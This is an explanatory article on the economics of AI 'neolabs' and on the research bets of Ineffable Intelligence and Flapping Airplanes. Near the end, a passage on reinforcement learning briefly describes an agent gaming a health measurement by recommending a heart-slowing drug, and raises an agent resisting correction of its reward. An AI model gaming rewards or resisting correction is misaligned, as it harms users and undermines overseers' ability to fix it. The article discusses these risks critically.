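Biotechnology investors can revise a drug's price after each clinical trial. Suppose a hypothetical drug would be worth $2 billion if regulators approved it. If one in ten drugs at its stage is eventually approved, its expected value is $200 million, before subtracting the cost of the trials and allowing for the wait. If passing the next trial raises the odds to three in ten, the expected value rises to $600 million. If the drug fails that trial, its value falls to almost nothing. Investors may disagree about these odds, but they can base their estimates on records of thousands of earlier drugs.

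Nobody has such records for new ways of building AI. According to the Leonis report that Founder Park translated, neolab investors look instead at prominent hires, large commitments of computing power, partnerships, and internal test results that the company chooses to show them. Any of these may improve the odds, but an investor can't compare one laboratory's private test with another's, and hires and computing power are only inputs to research. Dean's announcement, for example, says that Discovery Loop's staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere "based on various metrics", which an outsider can't turn into a probability of success.

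Neolabs have one advantage over drug companies, since a failed laboratory may still have a team worth buying. Leonis cites Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, whose teams were still valuable to larger companies when the businesses could not continue alone. The team's value puts a floor under the price, but it may protect founders better than investors. Radical Ventures warns that when a large company hires the team and leaves the corporate shell behind, shareholders sometimes receive little or none of the money.

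To make up for the missing checkpoints, Leonis sorts laboratories by how much it costs to test their idea and how quickly a success would earn money. Sixty of the 119 have ideas that are expensive to test and would be slow to earn money. This group includes the superintelligence laboratories without products and most work on robots, world models and drugs, and it holds 60 per cent of the money. Another 24 are expensive but quick, and hold 30 per cent. The 26 that are both cheap and quick, which is what venture funds were designed for, hold only 8 per cent. The last nine are cheap but slow, and hold 2 per cent. Leonis puts safety research in this last group. It suggests that universities and charities are the natural owners of such work, and that governments are the natural backers of the first group.

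This is a useful way to think about who should pay, but to set a price, investors still have to estimate how likely a laboratory is to succeed and what it would be worth if it did.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any particular company. An investor pays $1 billion for 20 per cent of a neolab, which makes its post-money valuation $5 billion. The laboratory needs more money later, and the new shares it sells halve the investor's stake to 10 per cent. The investor thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success, and expects nothing back if it fails. The expected return is

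chance of success × final stake × value of the company on success.

To expect $3 billion back, the investor needs

$3 billion ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = $600 billion.

The company would therefore have to grow to 120 times its starting valuation. It would then be worth more than a third of what Joshi and colleagues say OpenAI, Anthropic and the other general-purpose laboratories are worth together. For investors just to get their $1 billion back on average, the company would have to be worth $200 billion. Tripling the money over ten years is a return of less than 12 per cent a year, which is not especially high.

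The answer depends heavily on the chance of success:

| Chance of success | Value needed for an expected return of $3 billion |
|---|---|
| 1% | $3 trillion |
| 2% | $1.5 trillion |
| 5% | $600 billion |
| 10% | $300 billion |
| 20% | $150 billion |

Two careful investors could easily put the chance of success at 2 per cent and 10 per cent, and little public evidence would show which was right. The first would need the company to be worth five times as much as the second would. If further dilution cuts the final stake from 10 per cent to 5, every figure in the table doubles. The value of the team matters less. If it allowed a failed laboratory to return half of the investor's money, the $600 billion in the example would fall only to about $505 billion.

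In the report that Founder Park translated, Leonis uses two hypothetical laboratories to show how much the entry price matters. The first is a superintelligence laboratory valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it ends up worth $100 billion, today's investor gets back about 2.5 times the original stake. The second is valued at $1 billion and needs only $300 million more, so the same outcome would return about 87 times the stake. If failure pays nothing, an investor needs a 40 per cent chance of the $100 billion outcome to break even on the first laboratory, and a little over 1 per cent on the second.

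The first example is also rather generous. A return of 2.5 times implies that later investors get only about a fifth of the company for their $15 billion, so they would pay nearly twice today's price per share before there is a product. At today's price, the return would be about 2.1 times.

### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect somebody else to pay more later. Neolab pricing is somewhat like this, because investors' enthusiasm raises the price and investors then treat the higher price as evidence that the labs are worth even more. Money has also arrived much faster than results. Radical Ventures estimates that neolabs raised about seven times as much in one year as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the seven years before ChatGPT.

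A neolab could also make a discovery and still lose its investors' money. Radical lists several ways this might happen: competitors copy the advance, a frontier lab overtakes it, or revenue grows but never enough to justify the price investors paid. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have reproduced every major design advance of the past three years. Leonis compares neolabs with the railways, which changed the economy but repeatedly ruined their investors.

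The usual reply is that a few enormous successes can pay for all the failures, and that can be true. Suppose 40 laboratories each sell 20 per cent of their shares for $1 billion, on the terms in the example. Together they raise $40 billion, about the same as Radical's total. If each has a 5 per cent chance of success, two should succeed on average. If both reach $600 billion, the investors' remaining 10 per cent stakes in them are worth $120 billion, three times what the investors paid for all 40, even if the other 38 fail completely.

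But this requires two new companies worth $1.2 trillion between them, which is about 70 per cent of the current combined value of all the private AI laboratories in NEA's count. Investors also need to own shares in the right ones. If each laboratory succeeds or fails independently of the others, a fund that picks ten of the forty at random has about a 60 per cent chance of holding no winner. The industry could do well while most of the funds that invest in it lose money, which would fit the ranking that Rothschild & Co describe.

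The laboratories' outcomes probably aren't independent, either. If one new method clearly beats the established recipe, the neolab behind it may become extremely valuable, and its success would hurt the neolabs that bet on other methods. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep improving the established recipe faster than anyone can develop a better one, most of the forty could fail together. Buying shares in all of them protects an investor against choosing the wrong new method, but not against the established recipe staying ahead.

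Leonis predicts that venture funds will move towards laboratories that are cheap to test, leaving the most expensive ones to governments, chip companies and very rich people such as Jeff Bezos, who has already backed the start-up Prometheus. It doesn't expect a general collapse. This shift could keep the laboratories running, but it wouldn't make the prices venture funds have already paid more reasonable.

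## What do the financing deals contain, and what does the computing cost?

In September 2026 the Financial Times ran a Lex column headlined "No product, no problem: investors place big bets on AI neolabs". The size of these investments is hard to establish because the sum a laboratory announces can be much larger than the cash it receives.

### Why an announced sum can exceed the cash

Investors often pay large commitments in tranches, which fall due on later dates or when the company meets a condition. OpenAI's deals are larger than any neolab's, but they show how this works. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest at the end of the year. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its corporate structure by then. Six months later Nvidia announced that it intended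 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into use. OpenAI would have had to bring ten gigawatts into use to receive the full amount.

Research milestones are harder to write into a contract than dates or gigawatts because the two sides have to agree in advance what counts as success, and somebody has to judge whether it was achieved. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a laboratory can train its model for the benchmark without discovering anything useful. A "convincing demonstration" of a new way of learning is closer to what the investor wants, but the parties could argue for months about whether it was convincing. Milestones do give investors a point at which they can stop paying, much as clinical trials do at a drug company. They also push researchers towards whatever they can show by the deadline, the kind of pressure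 Tworek complained about at OpenAI.

Some of the money may never reach the laboratory as cash. A cloud company can pay for its shares partly in credits, which the laboratory can use to rent chips but not to pay salaries. In a secondary sale, founders or staff sell shares they already own and keep the proceeds. Suppose a laboratory announces a $1 billion round and receives $500 million in cash at once. Investors promise another $300 million if a model passes a test next year, a cloud company contributes $100 million in credits, and investors spend the remaining $100 million on shares from the founders.

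Valuations can also mislead when investors buy at two prices within a few weeks, as they did at Ineffable Intelligence. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 million shares might sell 20 million new shares to one investor at $10 each, then 5 million more to others at $40 each, raising $200 million each time. The headline valuation would be $5 billion, which is the latest price multiplied by all 125 million shares. But the new investors paid an average of $16 a share, which would value the company at $2 billion. People who accept shares in place of salary need to know which price the offer uses to judge what it is worth.

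### When the supplier is also an investor

A chip company such as Nvidia can buy new shares in a laboratory for cash. The laboratory spends the cash on computing power from a cloud provider, which buys Nvidia's chips to supply it. Nvidia thus gets some of its money back through chip sales and still owns the shares. Google is also both an investor and a seller at Discovery Loop.

A supplier that invests in its own customer can get shares for much less than other investors pay. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the quarter that ended in July 2026, so products it sells for $1 billion cost it about $250 million to produce. If a laboratory spent all of a $1 billion investment from Nvidia on Nvidia's products, and would not have bought them otherwise, Nvidia would get $1 billion of shares for about $250 million, before tax and other expenses. In practice the cloud provider keeps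 part of the money, and the advantage disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has made at least 293 deals since 2023, and its portfolio is worth more than $100 billion and includes frontier labs, cloud companies and power producers (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026, *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*). Neolabs are a small part of that portfolio. GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI the virgin unicorns* lists Nvidia among the backers of three laboratories without products, Humans&, Ricursive Intelligence and AMI Labs, which had raised about $1.8 billion between them from all investors. Nvidia also invested in SSI in July 2026 (IT之家,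 2026, *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI*).

### Nvidia and Thinking Machines

On 10 March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of hardware, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is enough power for roughly 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The companies also agreed to design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's chips, and to give businesses and scientists wider access to open models. Nvidia made a "significant investment" in the lab, but neither company disclosed the amount.

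Nvidia was already a shareholder in Thinking Machines, having joined its $2 billion seed round in 2025 alongside AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised Thinking Machines on both the partnership and the new investment. That suggests the companies negotiated them together, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia made one a condition of the other.

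The announcement left out the price of the computing power and who would own the machines. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) described Thinking Machines as having "committed to use" the gigawatt, while SiliconANGLE reported that it would buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The Financial Times valued the supply arrangement at tens of billions, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The Next Web also cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. Thinking Machines had about 120 employees and had raised a little over $2 billion. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $2 billion would pay for 4 per cent of the capacity, so the laboratory would have to rent it, find somebody else to finance it, or raise far more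 money.

It has since tried at least two of these. On 22 April Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply Thinking Machines with systems built around Nvidia's GB300 chips. A TechCrunch source valued the contract in the "single-digit billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). Thinking Machines therefore pays Google to use chips made by Nvidia, which owns part of Thinking Machines.

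By September the laboratory was in talks to raise more. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a round of $1 billion or more, which would price the company at no less than $40 billion before the new money came in. It soon changed the size of the round to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia, but most other outlets had already copied the first figure, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, points out. The information came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an existing shareholder, which had told its own investors about the talks. If Nvidia paid $3 billion of a $6 billion round on those terms, its new shares would amount to

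$3 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $6 billion) ≈ 6.5 per cent

of the company. The whole $6 billion would still cover only 12 per cent of a $50 billion gigawatt.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics call the practice circular financing. They argue that Nvidia's own money pays for some of its sales, that these sales look like independent demand, and that investors then value both Nvidia and its customers as if the demand would last. In Nvidia's quarterly results statement in August 2026, Huang said demand was accelerating and partly credited "a golden age of new AI labs and startups". If the boom slows, Nvidia could lose chip sales while its stakes in AI companies also fall in value, which is why the analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that it was "double exposed".

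Nvidia's purchases of shares in other companies are large but don't explain most of its sales. They averaged about $19.4 billion a quarter, so if every dollar had come straight back as an order, those orders would have made up roughly a sixth of its $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter. The share could be higher, though, because a company that receives new capital can borrow against it and order more chips than Nvidia's investment would buy.

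Nvidia also supports demand without buying shares. Its credit guarantees total $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single data-centre project in Ohio. It has promised to buy cloud capacity that its partners can't sell, according to Hudson Labs' *Nvidia Q2 2027 earnings*. That promise is better evidence for the critics than any stake in a neolab, because Nvidia would be paying for computing power that no customer wanted.

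Defenders reply that the laboratories need chips and can't count on getting them later. The Next Web describes the gigawatt deals, some signed before the hardware exists, as a bet that whoever secures the most computing power first will keep an advantage. Huang has given a different reason, that he wants Nvidia's chips to run all the leading models. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said in Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025). Nvidia has to worry about this because Google makes its own AI chips and supplies them to other laboratories.

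If chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell everything it makes, and its investments affect who gets the chips more than how many it sells. This seems the better description of 2026. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said its suppliers were "working feverishly to build more". Once supply catches up, the same investments could start to prop up sales. Neolabs would then be among the weakest customers, because they have little or no revenue to pay for chips if investors stop funding them.

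### Who controls the laboratory

Investors who buy a fifth of a company normally expect some say in how it is run, often through a seat on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. At Thinking Machines, Murati has a board vote equal to all the other votes plus one, according to the newsletter Future Nexus, so she could outvote the other directors however many there were. The Financial Times writer Robin Wigglesworth was alarmed that investors would give $2 billion to a founder with no disclosed product and "bake in zero control".

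A founder with that much power can refuse to sell the company or to rush out a product. Murati turned down a takeover offer from Meta in 2025, The Next Web reports. But the other directors can't stop a founder who wastes the money or takes dangerous risks. Investors can still refuse to fund the next round, and tranches let them refuse sooner, so an investor who has given up votes has a good reason to ask for tranches.

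Public benefit status gives a company's directors an extra duty but gives outsiders little control. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American start-ups are registered, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. This protects directors who give up profit for that purpose. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares. If one founder controls the board, that founder mostly decides what the public benefit requires.

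Early secondary sales give founders another kind of independence. In the best-known large sale, OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI received none of the money. Founders of AI start-ups have more chances to sell early than they used to, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux*, and investors have not responded with stricter terms to keep founders at the company. A founder who owns 10 per cent of a $5 billion laboratory and sells a tenth of that stake gets $50 million and keeps 9 per cent of the company.

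A founder with $50 million in the bank can more easily turn down a takeover and spend ten years on a hard problem, but can also more easily leave. Companies usually try to prevent early departures by making people who leave forfeit some of their shares, but Axios argues that this threat is weak when almost every other AI start-up also offers a fortune.

### What the chips cost

One venture investor's published estimate puts the cost of 1,000 GB300 chips at $125 million to $150 million over three years, with 15 to 30 per cent paid upfront. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so the lower figure comes to

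$125 million ÷ (1,000 × 26,280) ≈ $4.76 per chip per hour,

and the higher one to about $5.71. The upfront payment would be between $19 million and $45 million.

Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt provides a rough check on the investor's estimate. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a gigawatt can run 500,000 chips, at $100,000 each. The investor's estimate is 25 to 50 per cent higher, which is plausible for a rental price because it also has to cover electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit. But Huang sells the chips, and he was giving an upper figure for data centres in general, so the comparison only shows that the estimate is about the right size.

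At these prices, $10 million rents 1,000 chips for 10 to 12 weeks. Suppose a laboratory spends that much on training a model, then charges customers $2 per million tokens. If running the model costs half of that, the laboratory keeps $1 per million tokens. To recover the training cost it has to serve

$10 million ÷ $1 per million tokens = 10 million × 1 million = 10 trillion tokens.

With a million daily users who each receive ten replies of 1,000 tokens, the laboratory would serve 10 billion tokens a day and take 1,000 days, or almost three years, to reach 10 trillion. Competitors would probably have released better models long before then. If they forced the price down to $1.50 while the running cost stayed at $1, the laboratory would keep 50 cents and need 20 trillion tokens. The calculation also leaves out failed experiments. If nine equally expensive runs failed before one succeeded,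 the original 10 trillion tokens would become 100 trillion.

### How long would $1 billion last?

A hypothetical laboratory receives the full $1 billion in cash and earns no revenue or interest. It spends $75 million a year on staff and everything else except chips. It rents GB300s for three years at $137.5 million per 1,000, the middle of the investor's range, and pays 20 per cent upfront and the rest in equal monthly instalments.

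With 10,000 chips, the contract costs $1,375 million. The laboratory pays $275 million at the start, which leaves $725 million. It then spends about $30.6 million a month on chips and $6.2 million on everything else:

$725 million ÷ $36.8 million ≈ 20 months.

| Chips rented | Three-year contract | Paid upfront | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $138 million | $28 million | Full three years, with $638 million left |
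| 5,000 | $688 million | $138 million | Full three years, with $88 million left |
| 10,000 | $1,375 million | $275 million | About 20 months |
| 20,000 | $2,750 million | $550 million | Less than 7 months |

The laboratory with 10,000 chips would still owe about $500 million on its contract when it ran out of cash. A cloud provider might refuse to sign unless another company guaranteed the payments, which makes a rich supplier such as Nvidia an attractive shareholder. If investors paid half of the $1 billion at the start and the rest only after a research milestone, the laboratory would have about six months to reach it.

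Sales could extend these periods, but they would have to be very large. The laboratory with 10,000 chips spends an average of about $533 million a year over the contract. If it kept $1 per million tokens after paying for the extra chips needed to serve customers, it would have to sell 533 trillion tokens a year to break even.

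## Can AI learn from its own experience instead of human text?

Two of the best-funded neolabs think today's models depend too heavily on human text. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving Google DeepMind, wants to build a system that learns everything from its own actions. Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco, wants to build models that need only a small fraction of the data to learn as much as today's models do.

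### Reinforcement learning

Silver's method is reinforcement learning. The program that learns, called the agent, is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard. It takes an action, such as moving a knight, which leads to a new state and sometimes to a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible in the long run.

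Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The programmer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, today. If γ is 0.99, it is worth about 0.91. A higher γ lets the agent accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but it also makes it harder to tell which of many earlier actions deserves the credit.

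Many programs deal with the credit problem by estimating the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward they expect from there on. Suppose a program values a position at 0.50, makes a move that earns no reward, and values the new position at 0.80. If γ is 1, the first estimate looks 0.30 too low, so the program raises it by part of the difference, perhaps to 0.53. Over many games, these adjustments spread information about who won back to the earlier moves. Richard Sutton published this method, temporal difference learning, in 1988, and by 1994 a backgammon program that used it was playing at master level. Sutton later wrote the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement learning* (2018), with Andrew Barto.

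### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to copy. It started with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats five steps:

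1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches a tree of possible continuations, and at each branch it follows the move with the highest score,

   Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total for all moves from this position. The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to promising moves it has hardly tried.
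2. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program updates the averages for every move on the way there.
3. After 800 of these trips down the tree, the program plays one of the moves it tried most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result: win, draw or loss.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the real result.

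Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the penalty in the last step is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where z is the real result and v the network's estimate of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the search that went to that move. Say the network gives three moves probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and the search then tries them 480, 240 and 80 times. The new targets are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The next search starts from those better guesses, so it wastes less time on bad moves and produces better targets again.

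Because the rules are known, the program can work out exactly which position follows any move, so it needs only computing time to search ahead. The clear winner gives it a reward that is always right and can't be inflated by tricks. Self-play also gives it a well-matched opponent. Even two players making random moves will finish a game, and sometimes one of them wins, so the program can learn from the start.

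Silver's backers treat this history as evidence that human data holds a system back. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which explains why Sequoia Capital invested, Huang and Lin say DeepMind raised its Go program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 by removing human games from training. DeepMind's 2017 paper suggests that this change had a smaller effect. It rates the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games, at 5,185. A third program, AlphaGo Master, used the newer network design and algorithm but still learned from human games, and it reached 4,858. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new design and algorithm, though the comparison does show that a Go program can do without human games.

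### The case against human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for using this approach more widely. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality text that can still improve a strong model. That text also doesn't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has discovered yet. Training on text written by a fixed model helps only for a while, because the learner soon surpasses that model. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions gets harder and more useful data as it improves.

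Silver and Sutton also object to how developers reward models. If an expert reads a model's answer and scores it, the model can't discover strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of the model's actions. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone can eat a cake and report whether it was good, instead of judging the recipe by reading it.

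In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver called human data "a kind of fossil fuel" and imagined a language model trained in a society that believed the Earth was flat. He said the model would keep believing this, however much it improved its own code, unless it could interact with the world. The example is a little unfair, because that society's writings might well describe ships sinking below the horizon and a round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse. A model that reasoned well could notice the conflict, though reasoning can only partly make up for observations that nobody has made.

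The essay's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof started with human proofs. Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek's reasoning model, which learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning after its developers had pretrained it on human text. The limit they describe applies to models that only imitate people. It isn't a reason to avoid human text altogether, and they don't claim it is.

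### What Ineffable would do differently

Frontier labs already use reinforcement learning on their language models. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* credits it with AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" models. *InftyThink+* (2026), a paper on training models to reason at length, includes a short proof of what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. A model trained to imitate worked examples is penalized only according to how much probability it gives their text, regardless of whether its final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer directly, however the model reached it.

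Ineffable intends to drop the imitation stage. Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as having no pretraining and no human data.

| System | Starts from | Practises on | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights and the rules | Games against itself | Win, draw or loss |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 human proofs | A formal proof checker | Whether the proof is valid |
| Frontier language model | Huge amounts of human text | Mathematics, code and computer tasks | Automatic checks and ratings |
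| Ineffable's superlearner (planned) | No human data | Simulated worlds | Not disclosed |

Pretraining is useful in reinforcement learning because an agent can't learn from a reward it never gets. Suppose a model with random weights has to write a particular piece of code 20 tokens long, choosing each token from a list of 50,000. Its chance of success on one attempt is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Many other pieces of code might also earn the reward, but not nearly enough to make success likely. A pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

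Ineffable therefore needs tasks easy enough for a complete beginner, followed by harder ones. Huang and Lin hint at this when they describe an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". Someone has to design that world, and the designers' ideas about what is worth learning will shape the result. So Ineffable would remove human knowledge from the training data but reintroduce some of it through the tasks. This is in tension with Sutton's best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which he argues that methods relying on human insight eventually lose to general ones with more computing power.

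The company has the money to try, having raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver has promised to give any money he makes from its shares to charity. In June 2026 the company chose Google as its preferred cloud supplier. Google Cloud (2026) explains that learning from experience needs a different kind of computing, because the system has to generate its data while it trains. To train AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games that served as data and fewer than 100 newer ones to update the network.

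Among the researchers Ineffable named as "cofounders" in September, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Oh now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Lasse Espeholt helped build Google's weather models, and Alexandre Laterre led research at the London company InstaDeep, Kahn reported. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, describes the hiring as rebuilding an old DeepMind team. The AlphaStar team has relevant experience working without perfect information, since StarCraft players can't see the whole map. But AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, because the game offers too many possible actions to explore at random.

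Silver and Oh also worked on a DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm. According to *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, the new algorithm outperformed human-designed ones. This is probably the best public evidence that the team can still improve the method, though the researchers tested it mainly on video games, which have exact simulators and scores. Ineffable itself has no known paper or experimental result.

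### A world without rules or a score

Most problems outside games have neither an exact simulator nor a clear reward. Nobody can compute what a patient's body will do next the way AlphaZero computes the next position in chess, and doctors may disagree about whether a treatment worked. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents never moved from simulators to the real world, and that developers turned to human data partly to get around this problem.

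Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards. A health assistant could use heart rate, sleep and steps, and a science agent could use the strength of a material. But an agent can improve a measurement without achieving what people wanted. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart. To prevent this, Silver and Sutton suggest a second level of learning, in which a neural network would combine the measurements into one reward according to the user's goal and adjust the combination whenever the user was dissatisfied. This helps when bad results are quick and visible, but much less when the harm takes ten years to appear or when the user likes the advice and never finds out that it was wrong.

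If no exact simulator exists, the agent can learn an approximate one, called a world model, and plan with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari video games without being given the rules. It still had to practise on the real games, which it could play millions of times. A laboratory robot that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need about 120 years to run 44 million, the number of games AlphaZero played in nine hours to learn chess.

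Simulated worlds are much faster, but an agent can only discover what the simulation contains. Huang and Lin imagine a machine deriving the laws of physics from first principles, but inside a simulator it would derive whatever laws the programmers had written, including their mistakes. People are even harder to simulate. *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay criticising Silver and Sutton's proposal, names "other minds" as the proposal's difficulty. Ineffable expects its superlearner to rediscover language, but simulated agents inventing a language would have no reason to invent English. To explain its discoveries to people, the system would eventually have to learn from human speech or writing.

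Mathematics and computer code avoid much of this problem, because a proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid and running a program shows what it does. Ineffable's approach is therefore likely to work there first, but frontier labs already train on the same tasks with models that have first learned from human text. Ineffable would have to show that learning without human data eventually produces abilities those models can't reach, as AlphaGo Zero's developers could argue for Go. A convincing result would be a single system, trained without human data, that outperformed the best language models at several kinds of task that its designers had not built into its training environment.

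Silver and Sutton acknowledge that success would bring risks. An agent that pursues goals for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand. Silver and Sutton hope people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects, and they expect slow real-world experiments to limit how fast AI can improve itself. That limit would be much weaker at a laboratory whose agents learn mostly in fast simulations. Correcting a reward works only if the mistake is small enough to survive and the agent doesn't resist the change.

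### How much data do people need?

AlphaZero replaced human data with 44 million games of chess it played against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, less than half a per cent of that total. Needing so many games hardly matters when each takes a fraction of a second, but robots and medical trials produce data much more slowly, so the amount needed may decide whether the method works at all. Sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data, is therefore important to Silver's plan as well as to language models.

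Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training data of the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, and treating a token as roughly a word, the ratio is

30 trillion ÷ 100 million = 300,000.

According to The Decoder, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, which is in line with this rough calculation.

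The 300,000-fold ratio probably exaggerates how much better people learn than models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* discusses the comparison between self-driving cars and teenagers, who learn to drive in about 30 hours. The teenager has already spent years learning how objects move and what other people tend to do, so the 30 hours are more like fine-tuning a pretrained model. Children also get years of sight, sound and touch that a word count leaves out, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution. A large language model, meanwhile, learns dozens of languages, several branches of law and a lot of computer code, which no child does. A fairer test would compare how many examples a person and a model need to learn the same new skill when both already know the basics. People would often still need fewer examples, but probably not 300,000 times fewer.

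### What Flapping Airplanes is trying

Ben Spector's co-founders are his brother Asher and Aidan Smith, who had worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink. The three see the brain as proof that better learning algorithms exist, but they don't want to copy it. A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, and a chip can do a vast number of operations in that time, so they expect the best design for a system that runs on chips to differ from the brain's.

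The company has kept its specific research directions secret, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, but it has named parts of training it may replace. These include the loss function, which sets the training penalty, and gradient descent, which adjusts each weight to reduce that penalty. With gradient descent, each example changes the model only slightly, so the model may need to see a fact many times in different forms before it can use it reliably, whereas a person can remember a new colleague's name after hearing it once. A replacement would have to make larger changes from single examples without damaging what the model already knows.

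In a February 2026 interview, the founders said they were looking for thousandfold gains and guessed at three possible results. A model that sees less data might have to understand it more deeply, and so reason better while knowing fewer facts. Developers might be able to teach a model a new job with a handful of examples. AI might also become practical in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics. Ben Spector argued that radical ideas are cheap to test because most of them fail in the first small experiment, whereas a minor improvement needs expensive large runs to show that it lasts. That seems right for the ideas that fail, but one that survives the small experiment still needs the large runs, which is presumably one reason the company raised another $1 billion in October.

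By then Flapping Airplanes also had a more ordinary project. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has been developing an in-house alternative to Nvidia's chip software, and that Asher Spector called a 10 per cent gain in performance per chip "tremendously economically valuable". Customers would buy such an improvement immediately, but it wouldn't show investors whether the original idea works. Another laboratory, Core Automation, is also looking for designs that need less training data, and Flourish, led by Internet Explorer co-creator Thomas Reardon, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

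Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a similar effort in more detail. It reports that ten language models trained on 100 million tokens, each with 1.8 billion parameters, together match an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens. The first model learns from the text alone. Each later one learns from the same text and from the predictions of the model before it. Those predictions add information because they give a probability for each possible next word, while the text contains only the word the writer chose. Combining the ten models' predictions then cancels out some of their individual errors.

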